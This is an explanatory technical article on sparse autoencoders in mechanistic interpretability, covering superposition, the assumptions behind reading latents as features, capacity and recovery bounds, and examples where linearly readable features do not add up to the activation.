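# Limits of sparse autoencoders: do sparse features reflect how a model represents and computes?

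## What a sparse autoencoder does and what it assumes

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger one as a sum of a few directions, drawn from a long list that the SAE has learned. Researchers train SAEs mostly on language models and mostly for mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how trained networks arrive at their outputs. SAEs are attractive because their units, called latents, often match something a person can name. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) lists latents for the Golden Gate Bridge, sycophantic phrases and Hebrew script. Such matches make it easy to treat an SAE's latents as an inventory of the concepts the larger network works with.

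Researchers disagree about that step, and about how useful SAEs are without it. In 2025 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind gave SAEs lower priority after simpler methods did better in evaluations at detecting a given concept and at steering a model's output. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) recount this in *Position* but still defend SAEs as a way to find concepts nobody had thought to look for.

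### Activations, neurons and directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer it computes a vector of numbers for that token, called the activation, which often has hundreds or thousands of entries. The activation is a point in a space with one dimension per entry, and a direction in that space is a fixed mixture of entries. Projecting the activation onto a direction means multiplying the two entry by entry and adding up the products. The resulting number measures how far the activation extends in that direction.

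In some layers the model applies a nonlinear function to each entry separately. Researchers call these entries neurons. Interpreting neurons one at a time often fails because a neuron can be "polysemantic", meaning that it responds to several unrelated kinds of input. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. There is even less reason to interpret single entries of the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that one can multiply this kind of representation by an invertible matrix, which mixes its entries, and undo the mixing in the next weights to get an identical model.

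Elhage and colleagues proposed to look for features along arbitrary directions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, for instance whether the text is a question. The term is hard to define more sharply. After considering three definitions, they settled loosely on properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, which they admit is slightly circular. Their linear representation hypothesis is that each feature has its own direction, and that the activation is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's value. They based this partly on earlier evidence from word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". They also argued that because networks consist largely of matrix multiplications, a neuron in the next layer can pick up a feature stored along a direction in a single step.

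A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but for vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks use these nearly perpendicular directions to store more features than they have dimensions. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it by training a small network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important in perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it stored four features as two opposite pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. Because the directions are not all perpendicular, one active feature can look like slight activity in others. This interference stays low when few features are active together. Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear" how far the result carries over to real networks.

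If language models do use superposition, neurons are the wrong unit of analysis. So are the components found by older methods such as principal component analysis, because those methods cannot find more directions than there are dimensions (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*). Bricken and colleagues first tried to build networks without superposition, even allowing only one active neuron at a time. The neurons stayed polysemantic, because training to predict text rewards neurons that respond to more than one feature. For example, with one on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which calls for a different next token, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3 (about 0.82) if the neuron fires for one feature and ln 2 (about 0.69) if it fires for two.

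The remaining option was to leave the model unchanged and search its activations for a longer list of directions. Researchers had studied this problem, called sparse dictionary learning, since the 1990s, notably on natural images. Bricken and colleagues used SAEs to address it in language models, as did Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), independently, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*.

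### From activation to latents and back

An SAE works in two steps. The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a list of latent values $f$:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

Each row of the matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ is a direction onto which the encoder projects the activation, and the bias $b_{\text{enc}}$ shifts the result. The function $\sigma$ sets some values to zero. In the simplest version it is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so latent values are never negative: a latent is either off or on to some degree. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

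$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction that belongs to latent $i$. The full list of these directions is the dictionary, and the number of latents is the dictionary size. Bricken and colleagues, working on a layer of 512 neurons, trained dictionaries from 512 up to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations. Training adjusts all the weights to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

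The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The second is the sparsity penalty (the L1 penalty), which is $\lambda$ times the sum of the latent values. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still uses the same encoder, decoder and two-part loss. The decoder directions also need a constraint, because otherwise the SAE could halve every latent value and double every decoder direction, which would halve the penalty without changing the output. Researchers usually prevent this by fixing each $d_i$ at length one.

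As a toy example, let the activation have two entries, $x = (2.1,\ 0.2)$, and let the SAE have three latents with directions $d_1 = (1,\ 0)$, $d_2 = (-0.6,\ 0.8)$ and $d_3 = (-0.6,\ -0.8)$. Set the biases to zero and let the encoder use the same directions as the decoder, as Cunningham and colleagues did. The three projections are 2.1, −1.10 and −1.42. The ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, giving $f = (2.1,\ 0,\ 0)$, and the decoder returns $(2.1,\ 0)$. The squared error is 0.04. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the penalty is 0.21 and the total loss is 0.25.

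Now suppose the encoder had returned 2.05 for the first latent. The error rises to 0.0425, but the penalty falls to 0.205 and the total to 0.2475. Training thus favours the worse copy. This "shrinkage" is a known defect of the L1 penalty, which charges for the size of latent values when the aim is only to limit how many are active. Penalising the count itself is awkward, since a count changes in jumps and gives training no slope to follow. The main versions of the SAE differ in how they deal with this:

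- A ReLU SAE zeroes negative values and relies on the L1 penalty to push weak latents to zero as well.
- A TopK SAE, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, applied to GPT-4, keeps the *k* largest latents on each input, zeroes the rest and needs no penalty.
- A BatchTopK SAE, introduced by Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, keeps on average *k* latents per input across a batch, so some inputs can use more than others.
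- A JumpReLU SAE, introduced by Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, zeroes each latent below a learned threshold of its own and penalises the count directly, with an estimated slope.

With BatchTopK, Bussmann and colleagues saw one active latent on some inputs and more than 80 on others. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) still used all four versions in its experiments.

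Researchers usually describe a trained SAE with two numbers. L0 is the average number of latents active on one input. Explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction captures. It equals one minus the ratio of the SAE's average squared error to the error of always guessing the mean activation. For example, an SAE with an error of 0.04 explains 90% of the variance if guessing the mean gives an error of 0.40. At a fixed dictionary size, fewer active latents mean a less accurate reconstruction. Good scores on both measures don't prove that the dictionary is good. Gao and colleagues observe that an SAE of unlimited size could give every activation its own latent and reconstruct perfectly with an L0 of one, "while being completely structure-less and uninteresting".

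### Why the dictionary is not a basis

A dictionary with more directions than dimensions is not a basis in the linear-algebra sense, though papers on SAEs often call it an "overcomplete basis". With a basis, there is exactly one way to build each vector. In the toy case, $1.2\,d_1 + d_2 + d_3 = 0$, so the latent values $(2.1,\ 0,\ 0)$ and $(3.3,\ 1,\ 1)$ give the same reconstruction, as do infinitely many others. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) states that when features outnumber dimensions, the matrix that maps feature values to activations has no inverse in general.

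So even if we know the activation and the dictionary perfectly, they don't determine which latents are "in" the activation. The preference for sparsity does, by favoring one active latent over three. There is only one sparse answer under some conditions, which depend on how many features there are and how many occur together.

Classical sparse coding runs a separate optimisation for each activation, whereas an SAE computes its sparse code in one pass through the encoder. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) notes that this pass may return a worse code than the optimisation would.

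### Four assumptions that often travel together

Interpreting latents as features requires several assumptions, and the term "linear representation hypothesis" often refers to more than one of them at once. In the table, $z_i$ is the value of feature $i$ and $a_i$ is its direction.

| Assumption | What it requires | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Features are scalars | Each $z_i$ is a single number | Days of the week laid out on a circle |
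| Linear readout | Projecting $x$ onto some vector $b_i$ gives roughly $z_i$ | A value that only a nonlinear procedure can recover |
| Additivity | $x = \sum_i z_i a_i$ | A feature whose direction changes with the value of another |
| Sparsity | Few $z_i$ differ from zero on any one input | Position in the text, which has a value at every token |

Elhage and colleagues' 2022 definition of a linear representation assumed that each feature is a scalar. Chris Olah, a co-author, later called that confusing. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), he keeps two requirements: features combine by addition, and a more intense feature is a longer vector in the same direction. A feature with several dimensions can meet both. He is unsure whether linear readout should be a third requirement.

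It does need separate treatment. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, prove that additivity does not guarantee linear readout, and the three toy directions are enough to see why. Let them be the true directions of three features, and let the first two both have the value 1. The activation is $d_1 + d_2 = (0.4,\ 0.8)$, so additivity holds exactly. Yet projecting onto $d_1$ gives 0.4, and so does projecting onto $d_2$. A cleverer choice of vector does not help, since a clean readout of the first feature would have to ignore both $d_2$ and $d_3$, and in a plane only the zero vector does that. The information is still there. The activation lies in the wedge between $d_1$ and $d_2$, and only the values 1 and 1 build it from those two. A procedure that finds the wedge first gets both values right, whereas the SAE above returns 0.4 and 0.4 and rebuilds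 $(0.16,\ 0.32)$. An SAE needs both properties, additivity for its decoder and something close to linear readout for its encoder. (The converse fails too: features can be readable one by one without adding up to the activation.)

Sparsity is a plausible assumption because a given sentence touches on very few of the things a sentence could be about. But this argument leaves out how features occur together. In the extreme case, where two features always appear together in the data, no reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026).

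The choice of $\sigma$ adds its own assumptions. Hindupur and colleagues show that a ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from the others. TopK separates concepts by angle and, because *k* is fixed, works best if they all occupy the same number of dimensions. SAEs that use different $\sigma$ can therefore miss different concepts even when their scores are similar.

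None of this makes a direction meaningful to a person. In the discussion under his post *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith treats the interpretability of linear features as a hypothesis logically independent of whether features are linear.

### Features of the activations and features of the model

Even if all the assumptions hold, the SAE receives only one layer's activations, and its loss has no term for how the rest of the model uses them. The right features could be the ones represented in those activations or the ones the rest of the model uses in its computation.

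Features of the activations are the units that best describe the statistical structure of a layer's activations. One precise criterion is to choose the decomposition that describes the activations in the fewest bits. Features of the model are the units that the network's later computations read and write. The corresponding criterion is to choose the decomposition that gives the simplest causal graph of the whole model, where each node is a unit and each edge is the influence of one unit on another.

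A good description of a model's activations can rely on patterns that the model doesn't use in its computation. Suppose a model receives the day's temperature and the day's ice cream sales, and processes them separately. The two numbers rise and fall together in the data, so they do in the activations too, and a good description of the activations will use that correlation even though no computation in the model does. A language model's training text contains many such regularities, and the model has learned to use only some of them.

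There are still reasons to hope that the features an SAE finds are the ones the model computes with. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) states the linear representation hypothesis as including the claim that a model's computations can be understood as nonlinear operations on the same directions that represent its features. If so, finding those directions is a large part of finding the units of computation. Bricken and colleagues also argued that the SAE's limited power is an advantage. A stronger algorithm might recover features that the model itself cannot access, while an SAE, which resembles one of the model's own layers, should be about as good at recovering features as the model is. This makes it less likely that an SAE finds features the model cannot access, but it does not show that the model uses the features it can access.

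According to *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a "fundamental premise" of the method is that good reconstruction and sparsity together yield the model's true features. Bricken and colleagues did not commit to this premise. They said they were agnostic about whether models are really composed of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description", though they thought that finding similar features in different models was evidence for the first view. The question from here on is whether the features of the activations are also the features of the model.

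## How many features fit in a high-dimensional space and when they can be recovered

An SAE can find a model's features only if some procedure can recover them from the activations. A high-dimensional space can easily store many features, but recovering them is harder. The difficulty depends on how many features are active at once and on the recovery procedure.

### Room for nearly perpendicular directions

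The cosine of the angle between two random directions in a space of $d$ dimensions is zero on average, with a typical size of about $1/\sqrt{d}$. If each direction is written as a vector of length one, the cosine is the sum of $d$ products, one per entry. A single entry has a typical size of $1/\sqrt{d}$, so a product of two entries has a typical size of $1/d$. Each product is as likely to be positive as negative, so the products partly cancel and their sum has a typical size of about $\sqrt{d} \times 1/d = 1/\sqrt{d}$.

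For $d = 50$ the typical cosine is therefore 0.14, an angle of about 82°. For $d = 2{,}304$, the width of the residual stream in Google's small language model Gemma 2 2B, it is 0.021, or about 88.8°.

A model that uses superposition needs every pair of its directions to be nearly perpendicular. Garg and colleagues calculate how many directions can meet this condition. If every entry is $+1/\sqrt{d}$ or $-1/\sqrt{d}$ at random, the chance that a given pair has a cosine above $\mu$ in absolute value is at most $2e^{-d\mu^2/2}$. A set of $m$ directions has fewer than $m^2/2$ pairs, so the chance that any pair exceeds the limit is at most $m^2 e^{-d\mu^2/2}$. For a billion directions in 2,304 dimensions and a limit of 0.2, this is just under 1%, so the directions would almost certainly all lie within 12° of perpendicular to one another. In 50 dimensions, roughly one random pair in six exceeds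 the same limit. Because $d$ is in the exponent, doubling the number of dimensions squares the number of directions that fit.

This is a fact about geometry, and it holds whether or not a trained model makes use of the room.

### How interference adds up

Suppose something reads feature $i$ by projecting the activation onto a vector $b_i$. If additivity holds, the result is

$$\langle b_i, x \rangle = z_i \langle b_i, a_i \rangle + \sum_{j \neq i} z_j \langle b_i, a_j \rangle$$

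where the angle brackets stand for the projection. The first term is the signal and the sum is the interference from the other active features. Let the directions be random, let $b_i$ equal $a_i$, and let $k$ other features be active with the value 1. The terms in the sum partly cancel, and their total is typically about $\sqrt{k/d}$. A feature that is really present contributes 1.

| | 50 dimensions | 2,304 dimensions |
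|---|---|---|
| Typical cosine | 0.14 | 0.021 |
| Typical interference, 10 active features | 0.45 | 0.066 |
| Typical interference, 100 active features | 1.4 | 0.21 |

The typical error makes recovery in the larger space look a little easier than it is. A model with a million features has a million readings, and the largest error among them is about five times the typical one. With 10 active features in 2,304 dimensions, the largest error is about 0.33, so a threshold at 0.5 still separates present features from absent ones. With 100 active features, it is about 1, so a few absent features look as strong as the present ones.

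Interference is worse when features that occur together have directions with positive dot products. The errors then share a sign, so their sum grows in proportion to $k$ instead of $\sqrt{k}$.

### Why linear readout needs more dimensions

Garg and colleagues asked how many dimensions a layer needs to hold $m$ features if at most $k$ are active at once and every feature must be recoverable. If any recovery procedure will do, the answer comes from compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics that studies how to recover a sparse signal from fewer measurements than it has entries. Results from 2006 show that a number of dimensions of the order of

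$$k \log(m/k)$$

is enough. If each feature must instead be readable by a single projection, to within an error $\epsilon$, Garg and colleagues prove that

$$k^2 \log m \ \text{ is enough, and at least } \ \frac{k^2}{\log k}\log\frac{m}{k} \ \text{ is necessary,}$$

again up to constants, which here depend on $\epsilon$.

The upper bound follows from the near-perpendicular directions above. If all cosines stay below $\epsilon/k$, then $k$ active features together produce at most $\epsilon$ of interference, and keeping the cosines that small takes about $k^2 \log m / \epsilon^2$ dimensions.

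The lower bound must hold for every arrangement of the vectors, including those where $b_i$ and $a_i$ differ. The proof puts all the products $\langle b_i, a_j \rangle$ into one $m \times m$ matrix, whose diagonal entries must be close to 1. The matrix's rank, the number of independent rows, is at most $d$ because the vectors have only $d$ dimensions. A theorem by Noga Alon implies that if $d is too small, such a matrix must have a large entry off the diagonal, and so must the submatrix for any large enough subset of features. A counting argument from graph theory then shows that some feature has at least $2k$ others that each interfere with it by more than $\epsilon/k$. At least $k$ of those shift its reading in the same direction, so when those $k$ are active together, the error exceeds $\epsilon$.

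For a fixed number of active features, $k$, both compressed sensing and linear readout let the total number of features grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, which supports the superposition hypothesis. Doubling $k$ roughly doubles the number of dimensions needed for compressed sensing but roughly quadruples the number needed for linear readout. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a million features, 100 of them active. About 920 dimensions are enough for the best nonlinear procedures, whereas linear readout needs about 20,000. Both numbers are rough because they set the unknown constants to one. In the same group's simulations, the compressed-sensing constant was near 2, which would raise that requirement to about 1,840 dimensions. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, so it would still fall between the two requirements.

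The $k^2$ in the linear bound comes from requiring readout to work for every possible combination of $k$ features. For a typical combination of random directions, interference grows only with $\sqrt{k}$, so the number of dimensions needed to keep it constant grows in proportion to $k$. A model could therefore use fewer dimensions if the worst combinations never occur in its data. Nobody knows $m$ or $k$ for a real language model, and the theorems also assume that features add exactly.

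Adding a bias and a ReLU to a linear readout doesn't help much. Garg and colleagues show that the lower bound still holds if features are either on or off and the readout only has to distinguish the two. An SAE's ReLU encoder is a readout of this kind, and so is a neuron in the model's next layer, so the bound limits both. (TopK falls outside the theorem because it compares latents with each other.) If the next layer has to use a feature in one step, the model can't pack in more active features than linear readout allows, and an SAE's encoder could in principle read them too. A model that packs in more would need several layers to unpack them, and an SAE trained on one layer would have to recover features that the next layer can't yet read either.

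The proofs also bear on which of an SAE's weights to interpret. For readout to work, each feature's readout vector must overlap little with the *other* features' directions. Garg and colleagues construct a case where readout works even though all the features' directions are almost parallel to one another and each is almost perpendicular to its own readout vector. They start from nearly perpendicular vectors, then add one long vector to all the directions and a different long vector to all the readouts. The two added vectors are nearly perpendicular to everything else, so the readings hardly change. Such a construction is impossible if all the vectors must have a length close to one. In general, though, the model writes a feature along one direction and can read it along another, and an SAE's decoder may capture the first while its encoder captures the second.

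### One pass of the encoder against many steps

The nonlinear procedures do better than projection because they estimate the active features jointly. They can subtract the contributions of features already identified, whereas everything else in the activation acts as noise in a projection.

The toy dictionary from the previous section shows how. Its directions are $(1,\ 0)$, $(-0.6,\ 0.8)$ and $(-0.6,\ -0.8)$, and when the first two features each have the value 1, the activation is $(0.4,\ 0.8)$. The SAE returned 0.4 for both. To improve these values, we rebuild the activation from them and subtract the result from the true activation. We then project the remainder onto the same directions, add the projections to the latent values, and set any negative values to zero. Both values rise to 0.64. Repeating the step gives 0.78, then 0.87, and eventually 1, while the third latent stays at zero.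 The SAE performed only the first step of this procedure. Practical versions such as FISTA, a standard algorithm for this problem, add a small sparsity penalty and converge faster.

The amortisation gap is the accuracy that an SAE loses by stopping after one pass. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that this gap can't be zero if there are more features than dimensions and at least two features can be active together. This holds even where compressed sensing guarantees that exact recovery is possible.

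The proof assumes an encoder that gets every case right. When only feature 2 is active, latent 1 must be zero, so its projection must be zero or negative. When features 1 and 2 are both active, their projections add, so latent 1 equals the value of feature 1 plus feature 2's contribution. That total is correct only if feature 2's contribution is zero. The same holds for every pair, so no feature can affect another feature's latent, which would require as many dimensions as there are features.

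The theorem concerns exact recovery of every possible combination in a single pass. It does not quantify the gap, which may be tiny where linear readout works well. O'Neill and colleagues cite earlier proofs that a one-pass encoder close to the true dictionary recovers most randomly drawn combinations with high probability. The theorem does not apply to encoders with several layers.

In simulations by O'Neill and colleagues, mostly with 16 features in 8 dimensions, iterative sparse coding came closer to the true values than SAEs did. They also compared three encoders on layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model: a standard SAE, an encoder with one hidden layer, and an iterative method. One copy of GPT-4o explained each latent, and another used the explanation to predict which texts would activate it. The median score for these predictions was 0.83 out of 1 for the encoder with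 a hidden layer and about 0.6 for the other two. The iterative method, which the theory favours, therefore did no better than the SAE. O'Neill and colleagues attribute this to poor tuning, but the result means the experiment can't show that closing the gap yields better latents.

They also reject the worry of Bricken and colleagues that a stronger encoder might find features the model can't access. They see little sense in using only simple encoders when the activations come from many rounds of attention and feed-forward computation. That seems a fair point about how features get into a layer, but it doesn't establish whether the following layers can read them. A score for how well people or models can explain a latent doesn't measure this either.

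### When the dictionary is wrong

So far the dictionary was given. An SAE has to learn it, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues argue that this is where SAEs mostly fail.

In one simulation of activations with known features, feature 1 appeared only with one half of the other features in training and only with the other half in testing. The task was to tell whether feature 1's value exceeded 0.5. A linear probe, which is a classifier trained directly on the activations, can do well in training by using the features that appear with feature 1 as a cue, but this cue fails in testing. FISTA, a sparse coding algorithm, got about 97% right when given the true dictionary, for anything from 50 to 10,000 features, so the activations contained the information needed for the task.

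Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested whether the one-pass encoder was the main problem by keeping a trained SAE's dictionary and replacing its encoder with FISTA. The correlation between recovered and true values stayed at around 0.15 to 0.4, because the SAEs' dictionary directions were wrong. A classical method that learns its own dictionary, by alternating between FISTA and dictionary updates, reached about 0.75 to 0.95. TopK SAEs were an exception in small problems with 100 features, where their directions had an average cosine of 0.93 with the true ones.

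With 100 features, the classical method had almost solved the problem after 1,000 examples. As the training data grew, ReLU and TopK SAEs stopped improving and JumpReLU SAEs got worse. With 5,000 features, neither the classical method nor the SAEs found the right directions. That failure may be due as much to a lack of data as to the methods, because the training set stayed at 5,000 examples with 10 active features each, so each feature appeared in only about ten examples.

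The two groups' findings about the encoder and the dictionary are compatible if the encoder's limits lead the SAE to learn a worse dictionary during training. An SAE learns both parts at once, so it will favour a dictionary that its one-pass encoder can use over the true dictionary if the true one needs more steps. In simulations by O'Neill and colleagues, methods with stronger inference also learned dictionaries about 10% closer to the true one, which is consistent with this explanation.

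All these simulations use random feature directions, exact additivity and features that occur independently, except where they deliberately change which features occur together. The differences between methods are smaller on real activations. Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained classifiers for eight text datasets on Gemma 2 2B. Average accuracy was 95.8% with the classical method's codes, 95.6% with the raw activations and 94.6% with a TopK SAE's latents. The three were within 0.2 points of each other on the much smaller Pythia-70M. These tests contain no new combinations of features, because no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in natural text. They show that iterative inference is feasible at this size and slightly better, but not whether SAEs on language models fail in the way the simulated ones did.

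### Recovery when features are extremely sparse

In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) assume that superposition is real and derive in closed form which SAE minimises the reconstruction loss. Their SAE has no biases and no sparsity penalty, and its encoder uses the same directions as its decoder. They also assume that features are independent, that each is inactive with probability $S$, and that those sharing dimensions point in opposite directions or form a regular polygon. They conclude that, under these conditions, the SAE with the lowest loss has exactly the true feature directions, apart from their order and any unused latents.

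Even so, its latent values can be wrong. Suppose feature 1 has a dimension to itself, and features 2 and 3 point in opposite directions along another. If the features have values 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the activation is $(0.5,\ 0.2)$ and the latents are 0.5, 0.2 and 0. Feature 2 is the strongest, but its latent is smaller than feature 1's. Cui and colleagues call this feature shrinking. (The "shrinkage" in the previous section comes from the L1 penalty, which is absent here.) Feature vanishing is the more severe form. If three features point in directions 120° apart and have values 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the latents are 0.3, 0 and 0, so two active features disappear.

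The encoder causes only some of these errors. In the shrinking example, the values 1.0 and 0.8 produce the same activation as 0.2 and 0, so any method that favors sparse answers will return 0.2 and 0. In the vanishing example, an iterative procedure restricted to non-negative values would return 0.4, 0.2 and 0, keeping the second feature but still losing the third.

Both problems go away as $S$ approaches 1, because activations then almost never contain more than one active feature. When only one is active, all other latents have projections of zero or below, so the ReLU sets them to zero and recovery is exact. Cui and colleagues offer this as a possible reason why SAEs sometimes work well. But this condition is hard for language models to meet. The SAE that O'Neill and colleagues trained on GPT-2 Small had about 36 active latents per token.

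The exact-recovery result also covers only limited superposition, because it requires that no two feature directions have a positive cosine. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for at most $2d$ such directions, far fewer than the exponential numbers above. The pentagon that Elhage and colleagues found in their toy model violates the cosine condition, since neighbouring corners have a cosine of 0.31.

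Leaving out the sparsity penalty causes another problem. An SAE with four latents that point along two perpendicular axes and their opposites reconstructs every point in a plane perfectly, whichever way the axes are rotated. It therefore has zero loss on three features 120° apart, whereas the SAE with the true directions reconstructs the activation in the vanishing example incorrectly. So the closed form is not the minimum if the SAE has a fourth latent. The examples don't depend on it being the minimum, because an encoder with all the right directions still returns wrong values when interfering features are active together.

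Cui and colleagues show that the reconstruction loss can differ from the error in the feature values by an amount that depends on the interference between features. In the shrinking example, the reconstruction is perfect although the squared error in the feature values is 1.28. As a remedy, they propose reweighting the loss so that errors count more in dimensions of the activation that seem to carry a single feature and less in those that mix several. In simulations they use a dimension's variance as a proxy for how much it mixes features, since the true features would be unknown in practice.

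In simulations with low sparsity, the reweighted SAE recovered the true values better at a similar reconstruction error. On Pythia-160M, it raised an automatic interpretability score by an average of 3.8 percentage points across 12 layers. The score measures how well a language model can describe what activates a latent, so the increase is not direct evidence that the latents are closer to the model's features.

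### Geometry that random directions reproduce

Random directions in a large space are nearly perpendicular, so finding that a model's concepts are nearly perpendicular is weak evidence about the model. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, by Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, raised this objection to *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, by Park, Choe and colleagues. The earlier paper studied the vectors that a Gemma model uses to score possible next tokens. It reported that the direction of a broad concept is perpendicular to the step from it to a narrower one, and that the members of a category form the corners of a polytope, the many-dimensional counterpart of a polygon.

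Golechha and colleagues ran the same code on categories of unrelated objects and got the same patterns, and got them again after replacing the model's vectors with random, untrained ones. The vectors for "joy" and "sadness" were perpendicular, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Part of the reason is a preprocessing step called whitening, which rescales the space so that the vectors vary equally in all directions and pushes them towards being perpendicular. The rest of the reason is that the model has 2,048 dimensions, where random vectors are already nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of 0.022. Random vectors also form polytopes just as easily, because a random point in a space this large almost never falls inside the shape spanned by a modest number of others.

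Neither paper is about SAEs, but the same baseline applies to an SAE's dictionary. A random dictionary would also have nearly perpendicular decoder directions, so only a departure from the random pattern is evidence of structure. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) report such a departure in *The Geometry of Concepts*. Groups of latents that tend to be active together also lie close together in space, far more than random geometry would predict. Their dictionaries clearly have structure, but it could simply reflect which topics appear together in the text.

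## Why features that can be read out linearly need not add up to the activation

The bounds and simulations above mostly assume that an activation is a sum of features and test how well a procedure can recover the terms. Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, questions that assumption, arguing that a model's features can all be single numbers, each readable by a projection, without adding up to the activation.

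In *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) state the linear representation hypothesis as the claim that an activation is a sum of feature vectors. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) separates this strong version from a weaker one, in which projecting an activation onto a direction detects a feature and adding that direction influences the model's behaviour. It cites the success of linear probes, single-direction steering and SAEs as evidence for the weaker version. That evidence doesn't carry over to the strong version, because a probe can succeed along a direction that isn't a separate term in any sum.

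Garg and colleagues proved that features that add up to the activation can't always be read out linearly. They leave open when features can be read out linearly without adding up to the activation, as they can in Bushnaq's example.

### A thousand animals in fifty dimensions

Suppose a language model has a feature for each of 1,000 animals, and few are active at a time. Each feature has its own direction $a_i$ of length one, and all 1,000 directions lie in a 50-dimensional subspace of the activation space. The directions $u_j$ of 50 attributes, such as size, furriness and tail length, span the same subspace. For simplicity, let the $u_j$ be perpendicular to each other and of length one. The elephant direction is then a fixed weighted sum of the 50 attribute directions, with coefficients that are typically about $1/\sqrt{50} \approx 0.14$ in size.

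Different circuits (groups of weights that together carry out one small computation) read different directions. Some read animal directions, for instance to look up facts about elephants or parrots. Others read attribute directions, for instance to infer that a furry animal in the room may be a problem for people with allergies. Circuits that have nothing to do with animals can also read attribute directions. For example, the model might use the same size direction for houses and economies, and a circuit that stores a fact about economic growth might read it.

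Both sets are features of the model, because the model's computations use both. When the text mentions an animal, either set is enough to build this part of the activation:

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{1000} z_i\, a_i \qquad \text{and} \qquad x = \sum_{j=1}^{50} s_j\, u_j$$

Here $z_i$ is the value of animal $i$ and $s_j$ is the value of attribute $j$. Additivity requires the activation $x$ to equal the sum over *all* 1,050 of the model's features. But the sum over animals and the sum over attributes each equal $x$, so together they give $2x$.

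In a two-dimensional example, let size point along $(1,\ 0)$, furriness along $(0,\ 1)$ and "bear" along $(0.6,\ 0.8)$. When a bear is present, the activation is $(0.6,\ 0.8)$. Circuits that project onto these directions read 0.6 for size, 0.8 for furriness and 1 for bear. When each direction is scaled by its reading, size and furriness add up to the activation, and the bear direction alone also equals it, so adding all three gives $(1.2,\ 1.6)$, twice the activation.

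Halving the three values to 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 restores the sum, but these are no longer the numbers that the circuits read. Keeping the values and halving the lengths of the directions works for the bear but fails for a large house, whose activation is $(1,\ 0)$. The size circuit reads 1 and no bear is present, so the shortened size direction gives only $(0.5,\ 0)$. The only fixed lengths that reconstruct both activations are 1 for each attribute direction and 0 for the bear direction, which leaves the bear latent with no effect on anything.

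### Why the readings depend on each other

A 50-dimensional space holds at most 50 independent directions. The 1,000 animal directions therefore obey at least 950 independent linear relations, each of the form

$$\sum_i r_i\, a_i = 0$$

with some fixed list of coefficients $r_i$. Projecting any activation $x$ onto both sides gives $\sum_i r_i \langle a_i, x \rangle = 0$, so the raw readings obey the same relations whatever the input. There are 1,000 of them, but they can vary in at most 50 independent ways. In the two-dimensional case, the bear reading always equals 0.6 times the size reading plus 0.8 times the furriness reading.

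Superposition makes feature directions overlap whenever there are more features than dimensions, so overlap alone can't be what breaks additivity. Additivity breaks when the model uses an overlap as information. If directions are random, an elephant gives a small reading along the parrot direction, which is interference the model has to tolerate or remove. In Bushnaq's example, an elephant also gives a reading along the size direction, and a circuit uses that reading as the elephant's size. If "elephant" has the value 1 and size has the value 0.2, their sum counts the elephant's size twice, because the elephant direction already includes it.

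The animal sum also needs a threshold. Each raw reading is accurate to within about 0.14, but there are 999 absent animals and their small errors add up. If the 1,000 directions are evenly spread,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{1000} \langle a_i, x \rangle\, a_i = \frac{1000}{50}\, x = 20x$$

because the directions have a total squared length of 1,000, which even spacing divides equally among 50 dimensions. The same calculation for the 50 perpendicular attributes gives $50/50 = 1$, so the attribute sum works with raw readings. For the animals, something must set the small readings to zero, as a JumpReLU latent does. With random directions and a single animal present at full value, a threshold of 0.7 will almost certainly remove the other 999.

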